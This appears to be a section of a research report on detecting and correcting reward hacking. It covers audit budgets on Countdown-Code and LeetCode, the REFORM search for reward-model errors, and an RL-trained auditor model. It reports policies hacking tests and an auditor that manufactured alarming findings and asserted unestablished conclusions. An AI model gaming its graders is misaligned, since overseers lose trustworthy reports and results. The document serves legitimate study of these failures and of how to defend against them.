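The targeted audits used about half as many labels because fewer answers passed once hacking had stopped. They did not detectably change how often the model solved the problems. In a single run on Countdown-Code, hacking ended at 0.1% with targeted audits and 50.1% with random ones, and the model trained with targeted audits also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the new problems.

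The checking budget and the penalty both mattered. On LeetCode, checking 20% of the passing answers was enough, but when only 10% were checked, hacking ended above 40% in both runs. When the failure reward b replaced the penalty, checking the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than checking random groups.

Random audits can also work if the correction accounts for the answers that nobody checked. Two such methods greatly reduced hacking in Countdown-Code, but their policies' solve rates on new problems were 6 to 12 points lower than that of the policy trained with targeted audits. Li and colleagues also tested an adapted version of Moya and colleagues' correction in Countdown-Code, and hacking rose to 64.8%, though the original theory does not cover that adaptation.

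A program supplied all these labels. At a minute per label, one person would need 23 hours to produce the 1,385 labels, while the training run took about two hours, so keeping up would take about a dozen people, or training would have to pause. The researchers also treated the audit as error-free. If it consistently missed certain errors, the policy could learn to exploit those instead. The experiments covered only two environments, with small models and short runs that began after hacking had already appeared.

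Labels used in this way are training labels, and because they are not a random sample, they do not show how common hacking is.

### REFORM: searching for a reward model's errors

A developer can also look for errors before the policy finds them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide the search. Their method, REFORM, works as follows:

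1. Take the 5% of training comparisons on which the reward model has the lowest loss. Earlier work suggested that these influence it most.
2. Have a policy trained on human preferences write a new response to each prompt. At each token, it proposes its five likeliest continuations, and the method picks one that gets a low score but still reads fluently. The result should be a good response that the reward model underrates.
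3. Do the reverse with a policy trained on flipped preferences, to find bad responses with high scores.
4. Keep a new good response only if it scores below the original bad one, and a new bad response only if it scores above the original good one.
5. Add these pairs to the data with the correct labels, and train a new reward model from scratch.

In one example, a user asked how to launch a cyberattack on a bank. A garbled refusal scored −1.2, while a response that described possible methods scored 2.1.

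The search required no new human labels, because the method assumes that the first policy writes good responses and the second writes bad ones. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it increased the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. The new reward model's accuracy usually fell less than the old one's when the researchers made responses wordier, repeated harmful words or misspelled them, but it did slightly worse when they capitalised those words. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs was 62.7%, compared with 63.3% for the old model, a difference well within the margin of error for 512 test pairs. The researchers trained the new model from scratch. When they instead fine-tuned the old model on the new pairs, on another dataset, its accuracy fell from 68.8% to 51.5%.

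Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could label the responses the search finds, which would catch cases where a policy did not write what the method assumed. Like any search for likely positives, REFORM cannot show how many errors remain, so the developer has to audit the new reward model separately.

### A model trained to find faults

Models that look for faults can also exploit their graders. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Anthropic, 2026), Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours.

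The researchers first tried two pointwise rewards, which score each investigation separately. One measured how concerning the findings were. The other was a yes-or-no reward used in investigations of models whose system prompts contained a planted behaviour. The auditor hacked both, by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it had not established. With the first reward, it often pressed the model it was investigating to confess.

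A pairwise reward, in which a judge compares two investigations of the same model in the same scenario, held up better. However, false alarms stayed rare only when the training also included models with nothing planted in them. If every model has something planted in it, an auditor loses little by always raising an alarm. In the best version, these benign cases made up half of each training batch. That auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

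A developer auditing any grader that flags faults should likewise include harmless cases, and check them again after training.

### When to buy the labels

**Before training**, the developer needs a random sample to measure the grader's accuracy, and a second sample of the responses the grader scores highest. To get the second sample, the policy could write 100 responses to each of 100 prompts, and people could label the top-scoring response to each prompt. In the 1% example, about 63 of the 100 labelled responses would be bad, compared with about one in 100 random responses. The second sample cannot reveal a hack that the starting policy never produces. If the developer retrains the grader because of these labels, the accuracy audit has to come after the retraining.

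**During training**, the developer needs to label a small random sample of highly scored outputs and keep these labels separate from any used to correct the rewards. A small sample is enough to detect a large change. If a tenth of the highly scored outputs are bad, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Repeating this check every ten steps for 100 steps would take 300 labels. Checking this often is useful because the models in Countdown-Code that learned to cheat began doing so within 100 steps.

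New comparisons of the current policy's outputs can also help update the reward model. According to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), collecting preference data closer to what the policy now produces can reduce the mismatch between that data and the policy's outputs. The advice that accompanies the square-root-log law is instead to keep the policy close to its starting point.

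After training, the developer needs a new random sample from the final policy and a separate plan for rare harms. Ideally, the developer labels this sample before using the policy's outputs to train another model. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins only after GPT-5.5 had started training, and later found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in that model's fine-tuning data. In Countdown-Code, where 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples were hacks, a random sample of about 250 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one hack.
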